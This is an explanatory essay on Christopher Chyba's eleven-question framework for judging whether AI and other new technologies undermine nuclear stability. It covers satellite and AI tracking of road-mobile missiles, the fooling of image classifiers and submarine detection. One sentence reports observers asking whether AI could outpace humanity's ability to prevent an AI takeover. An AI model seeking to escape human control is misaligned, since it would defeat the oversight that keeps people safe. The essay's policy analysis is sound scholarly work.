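# Christopher Chyba on artificial intelligence, sensing and the survivability of nuclear forces

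## Chyba's framework for judging new military technologies

Christopher Chyba, a nuclear policy scholar and professor of astrophysical sciences and international affairs at Princeton University, has proposed a way to judge whether new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), make nuclear war more or less likely. According to his Princeton biography, *Christopher F. Chyba*, he served on the staffs of the National Security Council and the White House science office during Bill Clinton's first term, was a member of Barack Obama's council of science advisers, and returned to the science office to work in its national security division from January 2023 to January 2025. The proposal came out of *Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age*, an American Academy of Arts & Sciences project that Chyba co-chaired with Robert Legvold, a professor emeritus at Columbia University. The two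 also edited the spring 2020 issue of the journal *Daedalus*, which grew out of the project.

*New Technologies & Strategic Stability* (Chyba 2020), an essay in that issue, sets out the proposal. It remains Chyba's main published treatment of AI and nuclear forces. As of November 2026, Chyba's publication list (Princeton University, *Publications*) includes no later article devoted to the subject, and most entries since 2020 are in planetary science and astronomy. *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine* (Chyba 2025), a later article on nuclear weapons, does not discuss AI and refers readers to the 2020 essay for technologies that could make stability harder to maintain.

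### Survivable forces and stability

Chyba explains that a state can deter an attack by denial, which means convincing the adversary that the attack will fail, or by punishment, which means convincing the adversary that it will lose more than it gains. Denial is hardly possible against a large missile attack because missile defences can stop only a small number of long-range warheads, a point that Chyba and Legvold (2020) treat as settled in *Strategic Stability & Nuclear War*. The state must therefore rely on punishment, which it can threaten only if it will still have weapons after the attack.

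A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an adversary's nuclear forces before the adversary can use them. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by the forces that survive. If a first strike could destroy all of a state's weapons, the state's threat to retaliate would be empty, and its leaders would have a reason to fire early in a crisis. Survivability is the ability of nuclear forces to escape destruction in a first strike. If enough weapons would survive, the attacker gains nothing by going first, and the defender can wait. Chyba and Legvold add that this kind of deterrence always carries some chance of nuclear war by mistake, which may be small and is hard to quantify.

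Strategic stability has no agreed definition, so Chyba defines it as crisis stability together with arms race stability. Crisis stability means that states do not escalate to nuclear use, by choice or by mistake, even in a crisis or a conventional war. The certainty of retaliation deters deliberate escalation. Mistaken escalation is harder to rule out, because stability must then withstand false or misread information and breakdowns in nuclear command and control. Command and control consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications through which a state detects nuclear attacks and gives nuclear orders. Arms race stability means that rivals have reason to avoid cycles of weapons building that would undermine first-strike stability, in which neither side benefits from striking first.

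Trinkunas and Lin (2026), introducing a collection of essays in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, borrow Chyba's notion of a "new" technology as one that militaries have not yet widely fielded. But they define strategic stability more narrowly than he does, as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. Read literally, their definition leaves out a launch that nobody rationally wanted, which Chyba's includes. A good part of the worry about AI concerns such launches.

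### Eleven questions on three axes

Chyba drew up a set of questions to ask about any new weapon, whereas other writers had surveyed new weapons one by one. He limited the framework to the major nuclear powers and to technologies that could reach significant deployment within about twenty years. The questions fall along three axes, which he concedes overlap.

Chyba's framework begins with four questions about pace and diffusion. Is the technology itself a weapon, or an enabling technology with broad military uses? Do its cost, complexity, commercial appeal and the hands-on know-how it requires suggest that it will spread quickly to the other major powers? Can a state make important advances that its rivals will not see? Does the technology advance faster than governments can negotiate? Quick diffusion may be reassuring because it shortens the lead of the first state to develop the technology.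 Secrecy tends to do harm. Rivals can watch the tests that even a minimally credible missile defence requires, but they may learn of a new cyber weapon only when someone uses it, if then, and will plan for the worst in the meantime.

On the deterrence and defence axis, Chyba asks whether an attack with the technology could do enough damage to provoke a nuclear response, and whether the victim could tell who was responsible. An attacker who expects to stay anonymous is harder to deter. But the victim may identify the attacker anyway, or blame someone for reasons that have little to do with forensic evidence, and then retaliate. He also asks whether an adversary could mistake a lesser use of the technology for preparation for a first strike. A state that breaks into a rival's command network may only want to gather information, but the rival can't be sure of that. Finally, he asks whether credible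 defences exist and whether they would increase or reduce stability. US missile defence might help to deter North Korea, which has few long-range missiles, but China can see the same system as a means of destroying whatever missiles survive an American first strike.

The last three questions concern decisions in a crisis. The first is whether the technology improves a first strike so much that the adversary becomes more willing to launch first, or to retaliate on warning of an attack alone. The second is whether it gives leaders more or less time, and a clearer or less clear picture of events. Some technologies could help, and Chyba cites quantum encryption, which might protect a country's warning data against forgery. The third is whether a particular deployment would be prone to "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures to be expected in systems whose parts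 interact in complex ways and too fast for people to intervene.

### The same warheads in silos and at sea

Few of these questions have an answer for a technology in the abstract. During the Cold War, for example, both superpowers fitted missiles with several warheads that could each fly to a separate target. Chyba argues that such a missile is destabilising in a land-based silo that an enemy can hit, because the attacker can hope to destroy many warheads by using one or two.

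Counted in warheads, striking first gives an attacker an advantage whenever a missile carries more warheads than it takes to destroy its silo. Suppose it takes two warheads to destroy a silo, and two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, all in silos. If each missile carries ten warheads, each side has 100 silos, and whoever strikes first can destroy the other's entire force with 200 warheads and have 800 left. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 1,000 destroys at most 500 and has none left to face the other 500.

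The side under threat can make the same calculation. In a crisis it will feel pressure to "use 'em or lose 'em", a phrase Legvold and Chyba (2020) use in *The Search for Strategic Stability in a New Nuclear Era* when summarising the case for arms control. The United States and Russia tried to address this problem in START II, a 1993 treaty that would have required them to remove multiple warheads from their land-based intercontinental missiles. Chyba and Legvold note that it never entered into force.

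Basing missiles with multiple warheads at sea changes the assessment, because an attacker has to find them first. A missile submarine (SSBN), a nuclear-powered submarine that carries nuclear ballistic missiles, holds far more warheads than any silo and would be the most tempting target if an enemy could locate it. As long as American submarines remain effectively undetectable, Chyba judges multiple warheads on board to be less of a threat to stability, though he cautions that they may still feed an adversary's fear of an overwhelming first strike. His judgment of multiple warheads therefore depends on where a state bases the missiles and how well its adversary can find them.

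The effect of a new military technology also depends on doctrine. The British navy introduced the aircraft carrier in 1917 but long regarded it as a scout for the battleships. According to Chyba, Japan and the United States instead saw that carriers could change the nature of sea power, and built and used them accordingly.

### Why AI resists verified arms control

AI does badly on the first axis. Chyba classes it as an enabling technology, driven largely by commerce in the United States, and all the major nuclear powers are strongly committed to it, so it will spread. Some advances of military value will probably happen in secret, without anything as visible as a missile test to reveal them. Chyba remarked in 2020 that some observers were no longer asking whether AI would outpace arms control, but whether it would outpace humanity's ability to prevent an AI takeover.

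Verified arms control needs something that inspectors can find and count. New START, the 2011 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, which are physical objects on missiles that each state has declared. Software is harder to inspect because engineers can copy it in moments, and much the same image-recognition program might sort photographs of crops or pick out missile launchers. Inspectors would have to look almost everywhere, and even if they found the program, they would not know what its owner meant to do with it. Chyba finds it hard to imagine a plausible inspection regime for such a widespread technology, and says this difficulty is typical of enabling technologies.

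Chyba had reached much the same view of biotechnology years earlier. In 2004 Chyba and Greninger wrote that neither Cold War arms control nor the non-proliferation system was a good model for a field led by private and academic research. Two years later, in *Biotechnology and the Challenge to Arms Control*, Chyba explained that anyone who wants a nuclear bomb must enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, unless they steal the material, and that both processes take industrial plants that inspectors can watch. Biotechnology has no bottleneck that narrow. It also moved faster than diplomacy. The speed of DNA synthesis rose more than 500-fold between 1990 and 2000, while negotiators spent most of that decade on a protocol to the treaty banning biological weapons and ended without an agreement.

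The 2020 essay does not discuss whether AI might have a bottleneck after all. Developers train the most capable models in very large data centres, which are hard to hide and might in principle be a bottleneck, as enrichment plants are for nuclear weapons. That would help with limiting the training of large models. It would help much less with limiting the narrower programs that matter for finding missiles, because an armed force could probably train and run those programs on computers it already owns.

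The conclusion applies only to AI itself and leaves room for limits on the hardware that AI works with. States can verify the number and orbits of satellites, for instance, and Chyba regards formal limits on some weapons, such as certain classes of hypersonic vehicle, as technically possible. For AI itself, he recommends talks between potential adversaries in which each side would explain how it thinks a crisis could turn nuclear and what might prevent that. Such talks still count as arms control under the broad definition that Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave in 1961, which covers any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely or less destructive.

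Political conditions have since become less favorable to treaties of every kind. Chyba warned in 2025 that New START's expiry in February 2026 would leave no legally binding cap on American and Russian strategic warheads. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the United States, Russia and China are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals. In November 2026 the White House said that a meeting between Donald Trump and the Russian and Chinese leaders would touch on nuclear limits, according to Cook (2026) in *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit*. Some analysts oppose restraint on AI outright. The opening article in a July issue of the National Institute for Public Policy's journal (NIPP, 2026) calls AI arms control "a disastrous mistake".

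### Questions without weights

Chyba attaches no weights to the eleven questions and gives no rule for combining the answers, but they can still settle some choices. For example, the United States could respond to weapons that threaten its early-warning satellites by preparing to launch replacements quickly, or by spreading the work over many satellites so that losing a few matters less. Both make military sense. But a missile attack on the United States takes about thirty minutes, so a replacement due in some hours would do little to reassure leaders who have just lost part of their warning system. Judged by the question about stabilising defences, using many satellites is clearly the better choice. The list also prompts awkward comparisons with existing weapons, such as whether hypersonic gliders would really arrive sooner than the missiles that submarines can fire today.

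The framework gives no way to weigh conflicting answers. Missile defence, for example, may stabilise relations with North Korea but destabilise those with China. Counting the bad answers would not solve this, because the questions overlap and one of them, on first-strike advantage, could outweigh all the rest. A government that prefers superiority to stability would not be persuaded by the list either, and Chyba acknowledges that some advocates of new weapons have this preference.

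Other frameworks do not fill the gap. *Shifting sands of strategic stability* (2022), a report from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), assesses how feasible it would be to control the production, spread, deployment and use of ten emerging weapon technologies. A government could use this to identify what it can restrain, but that may not be what it most needs to restrain. Research summarised by CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, finds that the key determinant is the geopolitical setting and how responsibly states manage their rivalry, rather than the technology. Chyba would probably not object, since he insisted that any assessment be specific to particular adversaries, but the eleven questions do not measure that setting either.

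Another difficulty is that several of the questions are about whether a technology *could* do something, and for a technology as adaptable as AI the answer is nearly always yes. In a later report, HCSS cautions that alarmist accounts often exaggerate the risks of emerging technologies, but accepts that some do threaten second-strike forces. Distinguishing real threats from exaggerated ones requires numbers, such as how often a sensor passes over a given road, how far away a sensor can detect a submarine, and how long a launcher stays where an analyst last saw it. The 2020 essay discusses mobile missiles in some detail but gives submarines only a few lines.

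## Tracking road-mobile missiles with satellites and AI

Chyba tests his framework on AI mainly through the example of tracking road-mobile missiles, which are long-range missiles that travel on truck-like launchers and survive by moving and hiding. Russia and China have put some of their missiles on the roads because accurate warheads now threaten those in silos. Large numbers of satellites could observe the roads almost continuously, and AI could search the images for launchers in near real time. An attacker who knew where every launcher was could then try to destroy them all in a first strike.

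### Why missiles left their silos

A silo protects a missile only if enemy warheads miss by a wide enough margin. The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that warheads no longer miss by enough. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), they estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and would have about a 90% chance today. If warheads succeed or fail independently, firing two at each silo raises those chances to about 17% and 99%.

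Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, reports that half the warheads from the best American ballistic missile of the mid-1980s would have landed within 183 metres of the target, and that by 2010 this distance had fallen to 90 to 120 metres. New fuzes have since made the missiles about as effective as if the distance were 60 metres. A warhead's destructive radius grows only with the cube root of its explosive power, so an attacker who halves the miss distance can destroy the same silo with a warhead one-eighth as powerful. Chyba concludes that no amount of hardening will save a silo from a large warhead that lands within 100 metres, and that a first strike could plausibly eliminate most silo-based missiles.

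A road-mobile missile launcher has little armour, and its survival depends on the attacker not knowing where it is. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li Bin, a nuclear policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, used published photographs to estimate the dimensions of China's DF-31 missile and its launcher. He estimated that the loaded vehicle was 18 metres long and weighed about 56 tonnes, roughly the most that Chinese regulations allow on ordinary roads. He suspected that China had accepted a smaller warhead and a shorter range to make the missile fit.

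### Covering the roads from orbit

Persistent surveillance means observing an area almost continuously, so that analysts do not lose a moving target between images. If a launcher can drive at 50 km/h in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 55 square kilometres five minutes after the last image, and about 7,850 square kilometres after an hour. Launchers keep mostly to roads, which narrows the search, but the area still grows with the square of the time.

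No satellite system was close to five-minute coverage when Chyba wrote in 2020. Planet had more than 300 miniature satellites, which photographed all the Earth's land daily at a resolution of three to five metres. Capella Space was planning radar satellites that would cover every point on Earth hourly. He mentioned SpaceX's Starlink, a communications network that does not photograph the ground, only as a measure of scale. About 2,100 active satellites of all kinds were then in orbit, and SpaceX hoped to launch 12,000 for Starlink. From this he judged that tracking Russian and Chinese launchers "may not be incredible" within twenty years. He expected it to become credible first against North Korea, which is about one-eightieth the size of China.

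Satellites have multiplied since then. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, counted more than 5,800 working Starlink satellites in April 2024, and The Republic of Agora (2025) reports over 10,000 active satellites in total. Imaging has improved less. Planet's SkySat satellites could photograph a given place about six times a day at half-metre resolution, and the company planned to increase this to as many as thirty. Even thirty images a day would leave an average gap of 48 minutes, in which a launcher could drive 40 kilometres. Cameras also need daylight and fairly clear skies, which Fetter and Sankaran say occur over land about 30% of the time.

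Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar produces images of the ground, while moving target indication detects vehicles by the slight change in frequency their motion causes in the radar echo. Moving target indication is hard to use from orbit because the satellite's own speed changes the frequency far more than a truck's does. It also loses track of a launcher when it parks, so operators would need both techniques.

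Cost was long the obstacle to tracking mobile missiles with satellites. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 US Congressional Budget Office study of a 21-satellite radar system designed for this purpose. The system would have cost between $66 billion and $95 billion to build and run for twenty years, and could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20% to 40% of the time. Raising that to 75% would have taken 88 satellites, with each additional satellite costing about $1 billion.

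A small commercial radar satellite now costs $5 million to $10 million, but it surveys only about a hundredth as much ground as one of the satellites in the 2007 study. Matching one of those would take about 100 small satellites and cost $0.5 billion to $1 billion. The saving is therefore much smaller than one might expect from the price of a single small satellite, although a large group passes overhead more often. Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could provide persistent coverage.

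China and the United States want such systems for conventional war. China launched more than 400 satellites in about two years as part of a push for military surveillance and targeting, and the US Space Development Agency has begun to build large networks of small satellites. The US Space Force disclosed in 2021 that it was developing satellites to track moving targets on the ground, a task American forces had mainly given to aircraft. But a rival with road-mobile missiles can't be sure that these systems won't also be used to track its missiles.

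### Telling launchers from trucks

People or software must find the launchers in these images. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and a million other trucks. An image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, correctly identifies 99% of the launchers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the trucks. It will produce 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten will be real, and it will miss one launcher.

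Fetter and Sankaran give a more pessimistic estimate that a false-alarm rate of only 0.01% would produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher, compared with 10,000 in the illustration. The result therefore depends heavily on how far analysts can narrow the search before running the classifier. If they see a launcher leave its base and track it continuously, they have few other vehicles to rule out.

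Loss and Johnson (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, argue that AI will not get good enough at telling missile launchers from trucks. Photographs of trucks are plentiful, but photographs of nuclear missile launchers are scarce. A program trained on this data can score well by calling nearly everything a truck. In the illustration above, a program that never reported a launcher would be right 99.99% of the time. Developers can add artificial pictures of launchers, but the program will then flag more trucks that resemble them. The adversary can also conceal its launchers, change their design or tamper with the training data.

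Loss and Johnson wrote that AI could not learn rich concepts from a few examples, but AI models have become much better at that since 2019. They also compared the problem to finding the shortest route through a list of cities, where the number of possible routes grows far faster than the list. But searching twice as many photographs takes only roughly twice as much computing. Press expects programs to improve as they train on more data about missile launchers, because machine learning is designed to detect faint patterns in noise.

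Deliberate deception by an opponent is harder to dismiss. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program that did well at recognising a missile from one angle. When testers gave it data from a sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. Researchers have also shown that tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and that the same changes often fool other classifiers. A state might therefore learn to deceive an enemy's program without seeing it. Peacetime tests will not settle how well a program can resist deception, because launcher crews may save their best deceptions for a war.

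Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, a reply to Loss and Johnson, objects that AI would not work alone. Analysts could check its results against other images, send drones for a closer look and use what they know of an enemy's habits. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* similarly argues for combining satellites with drone video, phone tracking, security cameras and hacked computers. In the illustration, a second sensor with the same error rates would cut the 1,000 false alarms to about one and still confirm 98 launchers, but only if the two sensors' errors were independent. They often would not be, since a good decoy may fool both.

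Evidence from past wars is mixed. In 1991 the American-led coalition controlled the skies over Iraq but had enormous difficulty finding mobile Scud missiles. Lieber and Press argue that better sensors and faster data links have since made hiding harder, though they acknowledge that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge". Israel and the United States said they destroyed hundreds of Iranian mobile launchers in 2025 and 2026. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) credits impressive intelligence and the freedom to operate inside Iranian airspace, but cautions that outsiders do not know how many of the launchers Iran had dispersed or how well it had hidden them. The attackers could not expect to have aircraft overhead in Russia or China, so the Iranian case is better evidence about North Korea than about the two countries that most concerned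 Chyba.

### Hitting a launcher before it moves

Even after a launcher is found, it can drive away while the missile is in the air. Li puts the flight time of an American submarine-launched missile at 14 minutes from 4,000 kilometres away. In that time the launcher in the first illustration could reach any point in an area of about 430 square kilometres. The attacker cannot simply send the missile the launcher's new position. According to Press, American nuclear missiles generally accept no outside signals in flight, partly because an enemy could use the same channel to corrupt their guidance. In Chyba's scenario, the attacker also has accurate hypersonic weapons that could reach a launcher before the satellites lost track of it.

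Without such weapons, the attacker must bombard the whole area the launcher could have reached. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that this takes between several and a dozen nuclear warheads if the launcher is confined to a single road, and at least several dozen if it can choose among roads or drive off them. At a dozen each, 100 launchers would require 1,200 warheads, most of the 1,550 that New START allowed each side to deploy. The total rises to 3,600, more than twice the limit, if each launcher takes three dozen.

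A small force is much more exposed. Li assumed that China had twenty DF-31s and found that the United States could destroy them all if it knew where they were when the war began, even on assumptions that favoured China. In a later article, summarised in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *An Investigation of China* (2009), Li and Nie Hongyi warned that American submarines nearer the Chinese coast would shorten their missiles' flight and so reduce the benefit of moving the launchers. If the flight took 12 minutes instead of 14, the area in the illustration would shrink by about a quarter. But Li and Nie thought that China still had fairly cheap countermeasures.

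China could move its launchers in peacetime and hide them at new sites, and Li doubted that the radar satellites then under discussion could follow them if China took relatively simple precautions. He concluded that neither country could be completely confident of an advantage.

### Which countermeasures are safe?

According to Chyba, a state can defeat satellite tracking by using terrain and tunnels to hide its launchers, filling the roads with decoys, or jamming and hacking the satellites. It can also adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after it detects an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive.

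Chyba considers decoys stabilising in themselves because they make a first strike harder, but they also complicate arms control by making it harder to know how many real missiles the other side has. He is more worried about jamming, blinding or hacking large numbers of satellites. A state might do this only to protect its launchers, but its rival could mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. Launch on warning is also dangerous, because a state that retaliates before any warheads explode may be responding to a false alarm.

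Disguise works the opposite way to decoys, making the real launcher look like ordinary traffic. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile inside a vehicle that looked like a common articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran say that nobody could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads, even with the sharpest satellite images. Like decoys, disguise does not threaten anyone's satellites or require leaders to decide faster, but it would be a serious problem for inspectors.

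Sending launchers out of their bases protects them but may alarm the other side. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* describes a full dispersal as a dangerous step that no country has yet taken, and warns that it could provoke the very attack the launchers were dispersed to survive. 38 North, a website that analyses North Korea, says the war in Iran may tempt Pyongyang to disperse its missiles earlier in a crisis, or whenever American forces build up nearby. It also predicts more decoys, more launchers and perhaps many small bunkers.

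The most likely response to better tracking, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, is to build more missiles. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) reports that North Korea already has more than 200 launchers for its short- and medium-range missiles and has prepared to produce many more. Tracking North Korea's missiles, which Chyba considers the easier case, is therefore getting harder. Such buildups also damage arms race stability, because each improvement in tracking gives the other side a reason to add missiles. Lieber and Press argue against disarmament on the same grounds, that cuts in nuclear arsenals leave an attacker with fewer targets to find.

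### Why an imperfect system could still be dangerous

Loss and Johnson argue that the prospect of even one surviving warhead would make any leader hesitate to strike first. If so, a tracking system that misses one launcher in a hundred does not undermine deterrence. But the state that owns the launchers would be less reassured, because its one remaining missile might fail or be intercepted, and it cannot know how much confidence its rival has in the tracking system.

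Chyba therefore expects such a system to be destabilising even if it is "objectively imperfect and vulnerable". The targeted states might assume, whatever its owner said, that it was meant to support a first strike or that a change of doctrine could quickly turn it to that use. Kallenborn adds that in a crisis neither side would know whether a window for attack was open. Each might take precautions that the other mistook for preparations to attack.

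Loss and Johnson concede much of this. They write that states with small arsenals would find it hard to believe a promise that nobody would use AI to target their weapons. Such states might let local commanders decide when to launch, or keep warheads alongside the missiles, and either step makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a more recent article in the *Texas National Security Review*, similarly argues that the more confident a state is that its forces would survive, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with AI in its own nuclear systems.

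The sceptics have the better case that satellites and AI would not enable an attacker to disarm Russia or China in the near future. The attacker would need nearly complete coverage, very few classification errors and a way to hit moving targets, all at once and without a rehearsal. But Chyba could still be right about stability, because his argument requires only that Russian or Chinese leaders think such an attack might work.

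### Limiting the satellites

A promise about how a satellite system will be used won't do much to reassure a state that fears what the system could do. Chyba suggests that states could refrain from building satellite constellations so large and capable that road-mobile missiles become vulnerable. States could verify such a limit, unlike one on AI software, and it would also reduce space debris.

Such a limit would weaken damage limitation, which aims to reduce the harm from a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before they are launched. An American president would have to explain to Congress why the United States had chosen to leave Russian and Chinese missiles harder to find. Chyba calls the political objections obvious but says that supporters of a limit must answer them. In one of the strongest objections, Lieber and Press argue that the United States will keep improving its sensors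 for conventional war anyway, so restraint in nuclear targeting may give up options without reassuring anyone.

A cap on the total number of satellites would fall mainly on communications networks such as Starlink, which do not track launchers. A cap on radar satellites would be better targeted, and rivals could detect many of them by their transmissions, but a government could also place military sensors on commercial satellites. A crude limit might even conflict with Chyba's advice to spread early warning over many satellites. The limit would have to distinguish between satellites by what they carry, which rivals could not determine from their number and orbits.

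The prospects for such a limit look poor. New START expired in February 2026, ending a legal ban on interfering with the satellites each side used to verify the treaty. The talks the White House announced in November might address nuclear limits. But a limit on surveillance satellites would require more of the participants than a limit on warheads, because it would have to include China and would constrain private companies and conventional forces as well as nuclear ones. In 2007, Li made the more modest proposal that American and Chinese experts discuss what tracking could achieve, so that neither government would base its policy on an exaggerated idea of it.

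## Finding missile submarines

Missile submarines and road-mobile launchers both survive by hiding, but Chyba says far less about submarines. In a passage on multiple warheads, he calls American missile submarines "effectively invisible". He lists antineutrino detectors among the technologies that might help an attacker find them, but says they are probably the only technology on his list that will not be significantly deployed within twenty years. In a note, he mentions the strategist Paul Bracken's idea of using AI to analyse data from swarms of ocean vehicles, which Chyba considers less obviously achievable than satellite surveillance. He does not fully analyse how AI might affect submarine detection, or discuss how well Russian or Chinese submarines can hide.

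Other researchers were studying the question more closely at the time. ANU's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) describes an Australian project on whether missile submarines could stay hidden over the next thirty years.

### Why navies listen

Seawater conducts electricity because it is salty, so a radio wave that enters it drives small currents and quickly loses its energy. Radar waves fade within about a centimetre, so a radar satellite that can image a truck through cloud cannot image a submarine through a few metres of sea. Blue-green light travels furthest, but very little of it gets below 200 metres even in the clearest water.

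Low-frequency sound can travel hundreds of kilometres underwater. With passive sonar, a navy listens for the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. With active sonar, it sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. The submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the sender can hear the echo, so it has time to leave. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, judges that the most immediate threat to a missile submarine is passive sonar on a quiet attack submarine, a type built to hunt ships and other submarines.

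Engineers have made submarines quieter by isolating the machinery from the hull and redesigning the propellers, while growing sea traffic has made the oceans noisier. Stefanick writes that passive detection ranges appear to be shrinking despite better sonar. He cites the 2009 collision of a British and a French missile submarine in the Atlantic as evidence that it is hard for one nuclear submarine to detect another.

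### Antineutrinos from the reactor

Even a quiet submarine cannot stop its reactor from emitting antineutrinos, which have no electric charge and almost no mass. When a uranium nucleus splits, the fragments have too many neutrons. As some of those neutrons turn into protons, each emits an electron and an antineutrino. A reactor that produces 100 megawatts of heat emits about 20 billion billion antineutrinos a second.

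*Remote Reactor Ranging via Antineutrino Oscillations* (Wilson, Armitage and colleagues, 2023) calls antineutrinos "an unshieldable signal". But they pass through a detector almost as easily as through a hull, so the detector catches very few of them. *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (Bernstein, Baldwin and colleagues, 2010), which Chyba cites, estimates that a three-tonne detector 18 metres from a 100-megawatt reactor would record just over 300 antineutrinos a day.

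The particles spread out in all directions, so the number that reach a detector falls with the square of the distance. For a detector of *M* tonnes at a distance of *d* metres, the expected number of events a day is roughly

300 × (*M* / 3) × (18 / *d*)²

The three-tonne detector would record about one event a month at 1.8 kilometres and one every nine years at 18 kilometres. A detector would need to weigh 10,000 tonnes to record one event a day at 18 kilometres, and a submarine moving at a slow 9 km/h would travel 216 kilometres in that day.

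Even reactors that stay in one place are hard to detect from far away. According to the *Report of the Topical Group on Neutrino Applications for Snowmass 2021* (2022), a detector with a million tonnes of usable water could detect a 50-megawatt reactor 200 kilometres away within a year if few other reactors were nearby. With as many reactors around as in central Europe, its range would drop to about 50 kilometres.

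A navy could instead place detectors in straits and wait for submarines to pass. Hallsjö (2026), in *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos*, calculates that one 20,000-tonne detector in the Strait of Gibraltar would have about an even chance of noticing a submarine on the route least favourable to detection. The gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain is much wider, and about 80 detectors there would perform worse than the one at Gibraltar. American missile submarines can reach the open Atlantic and Pacific without passing through either. Chyba's judgement on antineutrinos therefore looks sound, and AI does little to change it, because a program might separate real events from background radiation but cannot recover particles that the detector never caught.

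### How quickly the search grows

If a navy loses contact with a submarine moving at 9 km/h, a day later the submarine could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 216 kilometres. That circle covers about 150,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Bangladesh. After two days the area is four times as large. An attack submarine that searches at 10 km/h and detects everything within 10 kilometres on either side covers 200 square kilometres an hour. It would need a month to search the first day's circle, and the target could be thousands of kilometres away by then.

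If the navy had no recent contact, it would have to search far more ocean. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that American missile submarines can reach targets in Russia from almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean, more than four-fifths of the world's total.

Russian and Chinese missile submarines patrol much smaller areas near home, known as bastions, which their navies defend with ships, aircraft, mines and attack submarines. Stefanick puts each country's bastions at about 3 million square kilometres and imagines ten American attack submarines searching for five missile submarines. He makes the task easier by assuming that the Americans know which part of the bastion each target is in, detect everything within 10 kilometres, have no false alarms and meet no resistance. Even so, they would need 180 days for a 95% chance of finding any particular submarine. The chance of finding all five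 is 77% after 180 days and about 10% after 60.

If better signal processing doubled the detection range and nothing else changed, the chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days would rise from about 10% to a little under half. Two months is still much too slow for a surprise first strike, and the searchers would also have to keep track of each submarine until they had found the last one.

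Stefanick therefore considers it more plausible to follow the submarines as they leave port in peacetime. That would occupy a large share of the American attack submarine fleet, which shrank from 96 boats in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

### Drones, magnets and wakes

Drones might take over some of this work, as in Bracken's idea. A small underwater drone cannot keep up with a nuclear submarine for long, so it would have to hand the chase to another nearby. Stefanick assumes that drones can signal to each other over 10 kilometres. Covering 10 million square kilometres would then take about 100,000 of them, plus many more in transit or under repair. AI could steer the drones but would not solve the main problem, which is that a signal strong enough to travel 10 kilometres would probably alert the submarine.

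Fetter and Sankaran reach a similar number by considering magnetic detection. A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor must be a thousand times more sensitive to detect it ten times further away. Conventional sensors can detect a missile submarine whose magnetic field is weak from a few hundred metres away. Superconducting sensors might detect it from a few kilometres, and quantum sensors at the theoretical limit from perhaps 10 kilometres. Natural changes in the Earth's field are far larger than the distortion from the submarine.

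If sensors were reliable and had a range of 5 kilometres, scanning the American patrol area once a day would take 10,000 aerial drones or 100,000 underwater ones. By the next scan, each submarine could be anywhere within an area of 150,000 square kilometres, as in the earlier illustration. Continuous coverage would take millions of floating sensors.

Satellites might detect a submarine by its wake. A shallow, fast submarine can raise surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which radar might pick up if operators already knew where to look. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a submarine 100 metres down and moving at 5 knots (about 9 km/h) makes no detectable waves at the surface.

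These estimates support Chyba's doubts about ocean swarms, at least in the open ocean. Narrow passages are easier to watch. Fetter and Sankaran think a line of quantum sensors across a passage such as the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, could detect submarines too quiet for sonar.

### What machine learning can add

Navies already use AI in anti-submarine warfare. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that algorithms combine acoustic clues from scores of scattered sensors. Sidharth Kaushal, a naval expert quoted in RUSI's *Transparent Sea* (2024), argues that the difficulty is sorting through more and messier data than people can manage, rather than a shortage of good sensors.

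Machine learning can help pick out faint signals from noise. It can also combine evidence, so that a weak sound and a slight magnetic disturbance in the same place might together justify sending a drone to look, even if neither would alone. And it can plan the drones' routes as new data arrive.

Any detection program set to miss fewer submarines will raise more false alarms. Averaging repeated measurements reduces random noise only in proportion to the square root of their number, so cutting the noise to a tenth takes 100 measurements. By then the submarine has moved, and the way sound travels through that part of the sea may have changed. Stefanick reports that published neural networks still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise, and that the most successful ones also draw on knowledge of ocean physics. No program can detect a submarine that is beyond the range of every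 sensor.

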